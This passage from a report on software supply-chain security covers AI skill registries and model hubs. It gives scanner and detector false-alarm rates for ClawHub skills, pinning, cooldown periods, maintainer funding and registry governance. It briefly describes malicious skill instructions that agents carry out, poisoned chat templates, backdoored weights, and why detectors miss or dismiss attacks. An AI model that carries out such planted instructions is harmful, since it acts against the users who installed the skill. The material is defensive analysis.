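| Static | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Passing all three scanners was weak reassurance, because 24.16% of the skills that did so still warranted review.

The rates describe the pool of 276 skills and may not hold for ClawHub as a whole. The pool included only skills whose current version exactly matched a copy archived on 20 March. This excluded every skill published or updated since then, and more than half of the registry was newer than that. The pool is 0.4% of the skills that all three scanners covered. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval for the language-model scanner's sensitivity runs from about 53% to 70%. The labels rest on two people's judgement.

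### Why most alarms would be false

The language-model scanner's 67% precision depends on the share of scanned skills that warranted review, which the published rates imply was about 39%. Malicious skills are probably much rarer, so a scanner looking for them with the same error rates would probably produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills are malicious. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true share. Applying the language-model scanner's rates gives:

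- malicious skills: 65,175 × 0.01 ≈ 652
- true alarms: 652 × 0.6106 ≈ 398
- false alarms: 64,523 × (1 − 0.8128) ≈ 12,079
- share of alarms that are right: 398 ÷ (398 + 12,079) ≈ 3%

Checking every alarm the scanner raises, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 2,080 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The scanner would also miss about 254 malicious skills.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share. The lowest figure below is the one Liu and colleagues confirmed in two other skill directories.

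| Assumed share of malicious skills | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 64 | 12,181 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 398 | 12,079 | 3% |
| 10% | 3,980 | 10,981 | 27% |

The calculation uses error rates from an audit of skills that warranted review, so the rates for malicious skills may differ. A simpler check is possible without these rates. The scanner actually flagged 22,863 skills, so even if they included all 652 assumed malicious skills, fewer than 3% of the flagged skills would be malicious.

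The number of flagged skills is a poor estimate of how many are malicious. *Red Skills or Blue Skills* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,502 ClawHub skills collected in March 2026 and found that the platform's signals marked more than 30% as suspicious or malicious. Most of these labels came from VirusTotal and a language-model reviewer. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies with no apparent ill intent, whose skills did inherently risky things such as running code.

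### Better detectors and their mistakes

Newer detectors do better in tests. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public hubs already used four, and the other two, including skill-vetter, came from the community.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
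| ClawHub's rule engine | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with the Qwen3.6 model | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Nvidia's skillspector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Adding a language model greatly improved detection, because rules seldom catch attacks written in ordinary prose. But if 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, even a scanner with skill-vetter's error rates would raise about 606 true alarms and 4,065 false ones, so about 13% of the alarms would be correct.

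The high catch rates may not carry over to new attacks. On a separate collection of skills, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious ones. Verdicts can also change between scans of the same skill. Across three runs of AI-Infra-Guard on one set of real skills, the verdict changed for 64.3% of them. An attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a rejected skill.

Many false alarms arose because a detector treated access to passwords or keys as suspicious without considering its purpose. For example, a skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked for sending an access key to the company that issued it, which is how users normally log in to such a service.

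The detectors that used language models often found the attack but let the skill through anyway. Depending on the detector, 64% to 90% of misses happened because it rated the danger too low or dismissed it on review. For example, skill-vetter sometimes detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no program to carry them out, even though the agent itself carries out a skill's instructions.

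These mistakes are partly fixable. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to nine, and it missed fewer attacks. Results with other models were less consistent. At the study's prices, scanning all of ClawHub with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 would cost about $76, so computing costs are not the main obstacle, although AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 would cost about $36,000.

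Looking at the project a skill comes from can also reduce false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills listed by the directory Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

The researchers then took skills that two scanners had both rated high-risk and used a language model to compare each one with the GitHub repository around it. A skill that deploys websites, for instance, looks less suspicious inside a web-hosting company's own project. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

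Most of the original alarms were probably false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many of these skills are malicious. An attacker can write a convincing repository or add a bad skill to a real one, and the model read only a small part of each project. Two people checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small could contain no malicious repositories even if 10% of the full set were malicious. The study also left ClawHub out of this step because its skills have no GitHub repository to examine.

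### Scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face shows warnings from outside security companies, including Protect AI. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Their study relied on Protect AI's flags but did not measure how often the flags were wrong or how many dangerous models the scanner missed.

Some attacks evade the hub's scanners. Fogel and colleagues' poisoned chat templates passed, and other researchers have gotten disguised malicious pickle files past PickleScan, a common scanner for that format.

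Users may also never see a correct warning, because Hugging Face displays it on a web page while most programs download models by name. In the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined, developers commonly passed a flagged model's name to a loading function. Some also switched on `trust_remote_code`, which lets the model's own Python code run. A loading library that refused flagged models by default would protect these users better than another label on the website.

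### Pinning

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash, so a later release can't replace it unless the user changes the pin. Pinning a version relies on the registry to keep that version unchanged. Pinning a hash is stricter, because the installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and rejects the file if it doesn't match. For example, when PyPI still accepted new files for old releases, a recorded hash would have blocked a malicious addition, while a pinned version number might not have.

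Pinning one package does not pin the packages it depends on, so users also need a lock file that covers the whole dependency tree. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM came through an unpinned scanner and did not affect users of LiteLLM's pinned Docker image.

Pinned software still needs security updates, and each new version may be unsafe. A waiting period before installing it helps reduce that risk.

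### Cooling-off periods

With a cooling-off period, an installer or update tool ignores a release until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody will find any malware before then.

The idea began as protection against broken updates. The update tool Renovate added a waiting period in 2019, partly because npm lets publishers withdraw a new package within 72 hours. Security became the main reason in 2025 and 2026:

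- pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, according to Robert, in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*.
- npm has offered an optional waiting period since February 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison notes.
- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (GitHub).

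Few projects turned on a waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had turned on a waiting period, and most of those chose seven days. None had abandoned it completely. Warnings from automated checking tools had prompted many to adopt it, which suggests that developers overlook the option more than they object to it.

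Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes. A developer who installs packages without a lock file can still get a release published that morning, unless the installer has its own waiting period.

Most of the best-known recent attacks ended well within a day. The figure for Nx, a set of tools for building software, comes from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*.

| Attack | Time from malicious release to discovery or removal | Shortest wait that would have been enough |
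|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | About 30 minutes to a public analysis | 1 day |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | 1 day |
| Qix, September 2025 | About 2 hours | 1 day |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 day |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | 1 day |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | 1 day |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | 9 days to a public malware listing | Possibly more than 7 days |
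| xz, 2024 | 5 weeks | More than 7 days |
| event-stream, 2018 | About 7 weeks | More than 7 days |

In these cases, the first day of waiting brings most of the benefit. A review by the security engineer William Woodruff similarly found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). Waiting also slows worms, since fewer maintainers install an infected package in the hours before it is removed.

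Both lists probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. Attackers can also write malware that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. Victims would then notice nothing during that period, although a scanner might still find the dormant code.

**Delayed security fixes.** A waiting period can leave users exposed to a flaw that a new release repairs. Dependabot avoids much of this by proposing security updates immediately. But this works only if someone has labelled the release as a security fix, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The delay matters most for teams that would otherwise update within hours. Many developers are much slower, and the npm projects that Miller and colleagues studied installed fewer than half of security patches.

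Waiting doesn't protect against accidental flaws either, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out, because these can sit unnoticed in a package for years.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, accepts that people usually discover attacks within days, but objects that those who wait to install new releases rely on others to install them first and take the risk. If everyone waited three days, malware that only its victims could notice would go undetected for three days longer.

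If everyone waited before installing new versions, malware that is usually noticed by the people running it would probably be found later. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 and the xz backdoor were both discovered this way, when someone noticed a crash or slow logins. Other malware is found before ordinary users need to install it. Koi's monitoring software flagged `postmark-mcp`, and an outside researcher analysed the TanStack packages within half an hour.

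The objection is a good reason to fund scanning of new releases, but it gives any one project little reason to install them immediately, because a company that updates on the first day helps others only if it watches closely enough to notice an attack.

### Install scripts turned off

npm's July 2026 change took away one of the fastest ways for malware to start. As well as ordinary install scripts, version 12 blocks the automatic compilation of native code, which npm used to start even for packages that listed no script (GitHub). Developers can save their list of approved scripts in the project's `package.json` file, so that colleagues and build systems use the same choices (GitHub). pnpm had turned off dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, 18 months earlier.

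An npm dependency installed directly from a Git repository could run an attacker's code during installation even when the user had disabled scripts. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that such a dependency could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git. For this reason, npm 12 restricts Git dependencies too.

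The new default would have stopped the axios malware, but not the Qix or node-ipc malware, which didn't use install scripts. Attackers can respond by moving their code into the package itself. The default still helps defenders, because that code doesn't run until someone runs the program, which leaves more time to find it. But some useful packages need their install scripts, and developers who approve every request without looking lose the protection.

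### Models, MCP servers and skills

Pinning a model on Hugging Face works well if the user gives a full commit hash. It protects against a stolen account, a reclaimed name and a later change to the chat template. Unlike a signature, it doesn't show who made the file, so the user's initial choice of version still matters. The Malspark scan caught Mir2k's models, for example. Someone who had pinned an early version of them would have kept a harmless template but still had the trojan.

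Users can create their own waiting period by choosing a commit that is at least a week old. This gives scanners time to find malicious code, but it does little against backdoored weights, which may go undetected for even a year. The nearest equivalent to blocking install scripts is to use safetensors files and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

**MCP servers.** A local server installed from npm or PyPI benefits from the same defences as any other package. Users cannot pin a remote server's version or delay its updates, because its operator can change the program at any time without changing the address. They can only limit what data they send to the server and what the agent may do with its answers.

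A user can pin a skill by keeping a reviewed copy or recording the commit it came from. Some directories make this easier than others. ClawHub stores its own copies, while Skills.sh downloads skills from GitHub when the user installs them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and a similar directory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names anyone could claim. Directories could prevent a new owner from changing what users install by storing a fixed copy of each skill they list.

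Pinning the folder does not pin other software that its scripts download. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated the problem with a harmless script that named a Python package without fixing its version (Li and colleagues). An attacker could publish a malicious version of that package after the skill had passed review, and the next run would install it. No scanner could find the malware during the review because it would not exist yet. The skill's author could prevent this with very little effort by pinning the package.

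A waiting period would have helped against the first wave of ClawHavoc, which Koi exposed within days of the first uploads. It would help less against a skill whose written instructions nobody has examined, and most skills on ClawHub have no comments or stars from users. For skills that can run commands, isolating the agent and limiting its access to passwords gives protection even if nobody spots the attack.

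## Paying, vetting and replacing maintainers

Pinned versions and waiting periods protect users from a bad release, but they don't reduce an exhausted volunteer's workload. The xz attacker became a co-maintainer partly because Lasse Collin was running the project alone and unpaid. Some companies and governments now pay maintainers, and a few organisations vet them or find successors for those who leave.

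### Who pays

GitHub Sponsors lets anyone donate to the developers they choose. Tidelift, which the software company Sonar agreed to buy in 2024, sells subscriptions to companies and shares the revenue among maintainers according to which packages its customers use. In return, maintainers promise to follow certain security practices.

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund combines money with training. Each project receives $10,000, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026). It gets $6,000 during a three-week security course and $2,000 at each of two check-ins, after six and twelve months. The fund started in November 2024 and paid $1.38 million to 138 projects in its first three sessions, as GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports. A fourth session added 50 projects.

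Alpha-Omega, part of the Linux Foundation, makes much larger grants. Google and Microsoft set it up in February 2022 with $5 million, and by March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million (Linux Foundation, 2026), an average of nearly $300,000 each. AWS, one of its donors, says the grants pay for work including full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. In 2024 the grants helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI (Alpha-Omega).

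In March 2026 seven companies and AI labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave another $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation. Much of the money is meant to help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated security reports they receive. When the donors announced the funding, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said money alone would not solve that problem.

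Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to commission specific work on widely used software. It chooses projects by how much other software relies on them and how vulnerable they are. By late 2024 it had invested about €23 million in some 60 projects, and it has since started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers.

One-off grants do little for someone who needs a steady income. The Rust programming language project is funding six contributors for at least a year, four of them as "Maintainers in Residence", with money from Google, AWS, OpenAI and others. *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence* (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026) describes full-time and half-time versions of the role. Sentry, an error-tracking software company, raised its yearly budget for open-source maintainers and foundations from $750,000 to $1 million (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars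 to Open Source maintainers*).

Funding can come with unacceptable conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant for tools to review every upload to PyPI automatically. It withdrew because the terms would have restricted its diversity programmes and let the government reclaim money already spent.

### Whether payment improves security

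The funders mostly report outputs. GitHub counts 191 newly published vulnerabilities and more than 600 leaked passwords and keys that its funded projects found and dealt with. The second figure is more useful, since an attacker can use a leaked key until someone cancels it. A rise in published vulnerabilities is harder to interpret, because a project that searches more thoroughly finds more of them.

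Better outcomes would include fewer takeovers, faster fixes and fewer abandoned projects than among similar unfunded projects. GitHub hasn't made this comparison in its reports on the fund, but it could do so by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

Research on donations is mixed. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite earlier work in which donations did not consistently increase development. Conti and colleagues (2023) studied about 100,000 GitHub users and found that developers who signed up for GitHub Sponsors became more productive. However, those who then received a sponsorship started fewer new projects and did less community work, while their coding effort held steady. This could help security if they spent the time on their existing projects, but hurt it if they reviewed less of other people's code.

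In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to have adopted important security practices. Tidelift sells a service based on paying maintainers, and well-run projects may attract money more easily, so the survey doesn't show that payment caused the difference.

### Whether the money reaches the right packages

Tsakpinis and colleagues compared the packages that three schemes support with the 730 that dominate their model of PyPI. The model measures how much the whole registry would gain or lose if a package's maintenance score rose to its maximum or fell to zero.

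| Packages supported by | Number | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible decline | Kept by one maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidelift (full support only) | 277 | 23% | 39% | 36.5% |
| Ecosyste.ms, which funds widely reused projects | 97 | 26% | 38% | 23.7% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% | 26.2% |
| The model's own choice | 730 | 80% | 82% | 42.6% |

The model's selection scores highest partly because the researchers chose its packages with the same measure they used to score all four groups. It is also several times larger than the Tidelift and Ecosyste.ms groups, so its higher score doesn't mean that those schemes choose badly. Ecosyste.ms covers about as much as Tidelift with a third as many packages.

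GitHub Sponsors does worst for its size. The researchers counted a package if its owner had ever received a donation, and even with this generous rule, the program achieved little more than a quarter of the possible improvement. Donors seem to spread their money over many packages that few other packages depend on.

All three schemes cover more of the possible decline than of the possible improvement, which suggests that they favour packages already in good health. This suits a funder who wants to keep important maintainers from quitting, but it helps less with important packages that have already been neglected.

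A funder could get most of the benefit from a simpler ranking, PageRank, which scores a package by how many important packages depend on it. The researchers found that the top 730 packages by PageRank covered 70% of the possible improvement and 85% of the possible decline.

Paying the right people is also hard in practice. Of the 730 packages, 705 gave contact details but only 245 had a donation link. At GitHub's rate of $10,000 each, supporting all 730 would cost $7.3 million, well under the $12.5 million that the AI labs and cloud companies gave in March 2026. The model can't show how much $10,000 would improve a package, because it assumes that support raises the score to its maximum.

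### Vetting the most influential maintainers

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed that npm confirm the identity of its most influential maintainers, teach them basic security and make sure their accounts are well protected. They simulated this vetting, starting with the most influential maintainers, and counted how many unvetted maintainers each package still had to trust.

In the six-package registry used earlier, each package relies on an average of 1.17 outside maintainers, or seven when added up across the packages. If the registry vets Ana, who maintains the two packages the rest depend on, the sum falls to three and the average to 0.5. On npm in 2018, vetting about 140 maintainers would have cut the average from 39 to about 20, and vetting around 600 would have cut it to below five.

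"Halving the risk" therefore means halving the number of unvetted people behind an average package. This would halve the chance of a compromise only if every account were equally easy to steal and vetting made an account completely safe. At the illustrative risk of 0.1% per account each year, perfect vetting would reduce an average package's yearly risk from 3.8% to about 2%, while vetting that only halved the risk of each vetted account would reduce it to about 2.9%.

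Vetting may still be worth more than this calculation suggests, because attackers prefer influential accounts. But Josh Junon was already using two-factor authentication when an attacker phished him, so the account protection would have to include security keys that don't work on fake sites.

Vetting 140 people is affordable. GitHub's fund trained 219 maintainers in its first three sessions, although they worked in many programming languages and weren't chosen for their reach on npm. Model hubs could start with far fewer people. Three accounts that repackage other developers' models received about 24% of Hugging Face downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, so checking who can upload to those accounts would protect many users.

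Zimmermann and colleagues also considered reviewing the code itself, with npm holding back each release of a chosen package until it passed. Reviewing the 300 most important packages would halve the number of unreviewed packages behind an average installation, and reviewing 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. This would take much more work, because every new release needs its own review. One new release from each of the top 400 packages added up to over 100,000 changed lines, which would take 500 hours to review at an assumed 200 lines an hour. AI tools can now do a first reading cheaply, but a reviewer still has to deal with their false alarms.

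### Curated collections

Some software collections already put a second person between the author and the user. Debian is a version of Linux run by volunteers. Its own packagers take an author's source code, prepare it for Debian and upload it signed with a key the project recognises. conda-forge does similar work for scientific and machine-learning software. Its volunteers review a "recipe", which specifies where to get the source code and how to build it.

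| | npm and PyPI | Debian | conda-forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add software | Anyone with an account | Approved developers, or newcomers whom one of them sponsors | Anyone, after volunteers review the recipe |
| Review of later updates | None required | The packager's own judgement, plus automated tests | The recipe's maintainers approve them; a bot prepares many |
| Speed | Minutes | Usually 2 to 10 days to reach the testing version; new stable version about every two years | Often within days |
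| Coverage | Over 4 million entries on npm, over 900,000 on PyPI | Nearly 70,000 packages | More than 25,000 packages |

Reviewers of new Debian packages look mainly at licences and packaging, and conda-forge reviewers check the recipe much more closely than the code it fetches. Neither project reads every line of the software it distributes. They protect users largely by adding an extra person, who will probably not choose a misspelled package name, and a delay. Most of the npm malware of 2025 and 2026 lasted only hours, which is too short to reach Debian's testing version.

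The xz backdoor reached Debian. An account that was probably part of the operation had asked Debian to adopt the new version, and the packager built it from the tampered release archive. Review didn't catch the backdoor, but users of Debian's stable version were protected because that version updates slowly and still used an older xz.

Curators also make mistakes. In 2006 a Debian packager removed two lines from Debian's version of the encryption library OpenSSL to silence a warning. The change made the keys that version generated easy to guess, and nobody noticed until 2008. Users of the original OpenSSL were unaffected.

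The main limit of curated collections for AI is coverage. They can include PyTorch and other major libraries, but a new agent tool may be popular for months before a volunteer packages it. Developers who want it sooner will install it from an open registry.

### Finding a successor

The simplest arrangement is to have several active maintainers, so that the others can continue if one leaves. The Apache Software Foundation requires at least three members of a project's management committee to approve each release, and it moves projects that can no longer find three to an archive called the Attic. A foundation can also hold a project's domain name and trademarks, so they don't lapse when one person's credit card expires. But a tiny package with one author can't supply three reviewers, and few foundations want to take on thousands of such packages.

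Volunteer groups can look after abandoned packages. When a Debian packager gives up a package, Debian lists it as orphaned, and a quality-assurance group makes essential repairs until somebody adopts it. If a packager has just gone silent, anyone who wants to take over must announce the plan and wait 21 days for objections. This delay would have helped with the event-stream package, where a stranger got publishing rights by email.

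Jazzband, founded in 2015, adopted Python projects and let every member change any project's code. This made it easy for a newcomer to fix an abandoned project, but it also gave attackers more accounts they could use to change the code. Only designated leads could publish releases, which limited the danger.

Companies sometimes buy whole projects. Anthropic bought Bun, a JavaScript runtime with its own package installer, in December 2025. Such a purchase gives the developers salaries, though the new owner decides what they work on. It can also put users at risk. In early 2024, a company called Funnull bought the domain and GitHub account of Polyfill, a service that supplied code to help older browsers display modern websites. By June, the service was sending some visitors to malicious pages, and more than 100,000 websites were still loading its code. Login controls offered no protection because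 Funnull had bought its access legally. Websites that kept their own copy of the code were safe.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes companies that sell digital products responsible for the open-source components in them. Duties under the act depend on a person's or organisation's role. One role is the "open-source software steward", an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use.

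| Role | Main duties | Start date in the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturers | Design products securely, check components, list the main ones and supply security updates, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Stewards | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop | 11 December 2027 |
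| Unpaid maintainers | None, if they publish outside any commercial activity | – |

Only the manufacturers' reporting duty therefore applies now, and it covers both new products and those already on the market. The stewards' start date is less certain, because the article on reporting took effect early but the separate article that extends it to stewards isn't on the list of early provisions.

Accepting donations does not by itself make a volunteer a manufacturer, but selling the software or using it to make a profit in other ways may. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while stewards are exempt.

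From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could give companies a strong reason to pay for maintenance, since they will be liable for neglected components anyway. Volunteers could also get even more reports and requests for security paperwork that the law doesn't require of them.

The Act will affect AI registries mostly through their commercial users. Hosting other people's software on an open repository doesn't in itself make the host a manufacturer. A company that sells a product containing a model from Hugging Face will have to check the product's components. However, the Act defines software as computer code, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers weights supplied on their own.

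### Who runs and pays for the AI registries

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded within the Linux Foundation with backing from Google, Microsoft, AWS and others. A working group with members from several companies maintains the official MCP registry. Almost anyone can publish to it, and its designers expected other directories to copy its entries and add their own checks.

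Companies have built more selective lists on top of the official registry. Anthropic reviews the tools in the directory it shows to Claude users, and Docker packages selected MCP servers in containers that it builds and signs. GitHub lets businesses restrict its Copilot assistant to servers in a registry of their choice. A short list is much easier to check than the 21,643 servers Kraishan found in the official registry, but an approved remote server can change its behaviour after the review.

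Security funding has begun to reach widely used AI software. Alpha-Omega funded a completed audit of vLLM, a program for running language models (Alpha-Omega), and its *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025) announces audits of PyTorch and the agent framework LangChain. The programme also includes "rapid security reviews" of more than 20 projects, each meant to take less than a couple of hours of the reviewer's time and less than a couple of hours of the project's. GitHub's fourth session included LangChain, the agent OpenClaw, an MCP server called n8n-MCP and ONNX, a format for exchanging models.

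The libraries that researchers use to test and study models depend on other sponsors. The UK's AI Security Institute develops Inspect, a framework for evaluating models, and the nonprofit EleutherAI maintains another, lm-evaluation-harness. A $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation supports a university project behind NNsight, a library for examining a model's internals. Other interpretability tools, such as TransformerLens, each began as one researcher's project.

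None of these four libraries was among the projects in the last two sessions of GitHub's fund. This omission matters because an attacker who altered an evaluation library could make a dangerous model look safe. The four libraries have far fewer dependents than a package such as axios, so a funder who ranks packages by number of dependents would miss them. Adding all four to GitHub's programme would cost $40,000.

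### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. The sale had not closed by 4 December. The companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027, subject to approval by regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

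The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to harm rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026).

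The sale could help or hurt security. Huang says Nvidia's engineers can improve the platform's reliability and safety, and a rich owner can afford staff to investigate malware. Microsoft-owned GitHub bought npm in 2020 and has since tightened npm's publishing rules. But a registry doesn't need a large corporate owner to adopt good controls. PyPI, run by a nonprofit, has stricter login rules than npm and adopted trusted publishing earlier.

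The risk is a conflict of interest. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and whoever runs the hub decides which models to recommend, label as unsafe or remove. Promises in an announcement don't bind later managers, but regulators could make those promises enforceable by making them a condition of approving the sale.

### Curation and control

The ClawHavoc campaign's mass uploads to ClawHub are an argument for curation, because a person who read each skill before listing it would have stopped almost all of them. Most users can't judge a skill's instructions or an MCP server's code themselves, and a trusted list means they don't need to.

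The same power lets a curator shut people out. In September 2025 Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, removed several long-standing maintainers' access to the code behind the registry and its installer, citing supply-chain security. Limiting access is sound security advice, but Ruby Central did it without first getting the maintainers' agreement. Many Ruby developers saw this as a seizure of the project, and some of the former maintainers set up a rival service. The next month, the core developers of the Ruby language took over the code, while Ruby Central kept running the registry.

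An approved list can also hurt small publishers without removing anybody. A company that restricts its agents to such a list will miss good tools by unknown developers, and a curator that sells its own tools has a reason to review competitors' tools slowly.

This danger would be smaller if the registry stayed open and several independent organisations published lists of what they had reviewed. The MCP registry's design allows this, and a business could then switch to another organisation's list without changing its tools. Each organisation would need to fund reviewers, publish its standard and let rejected developers appeal. But if most agent products used the same list by default, its owner would have nearly as much control as the owner of a closed store.
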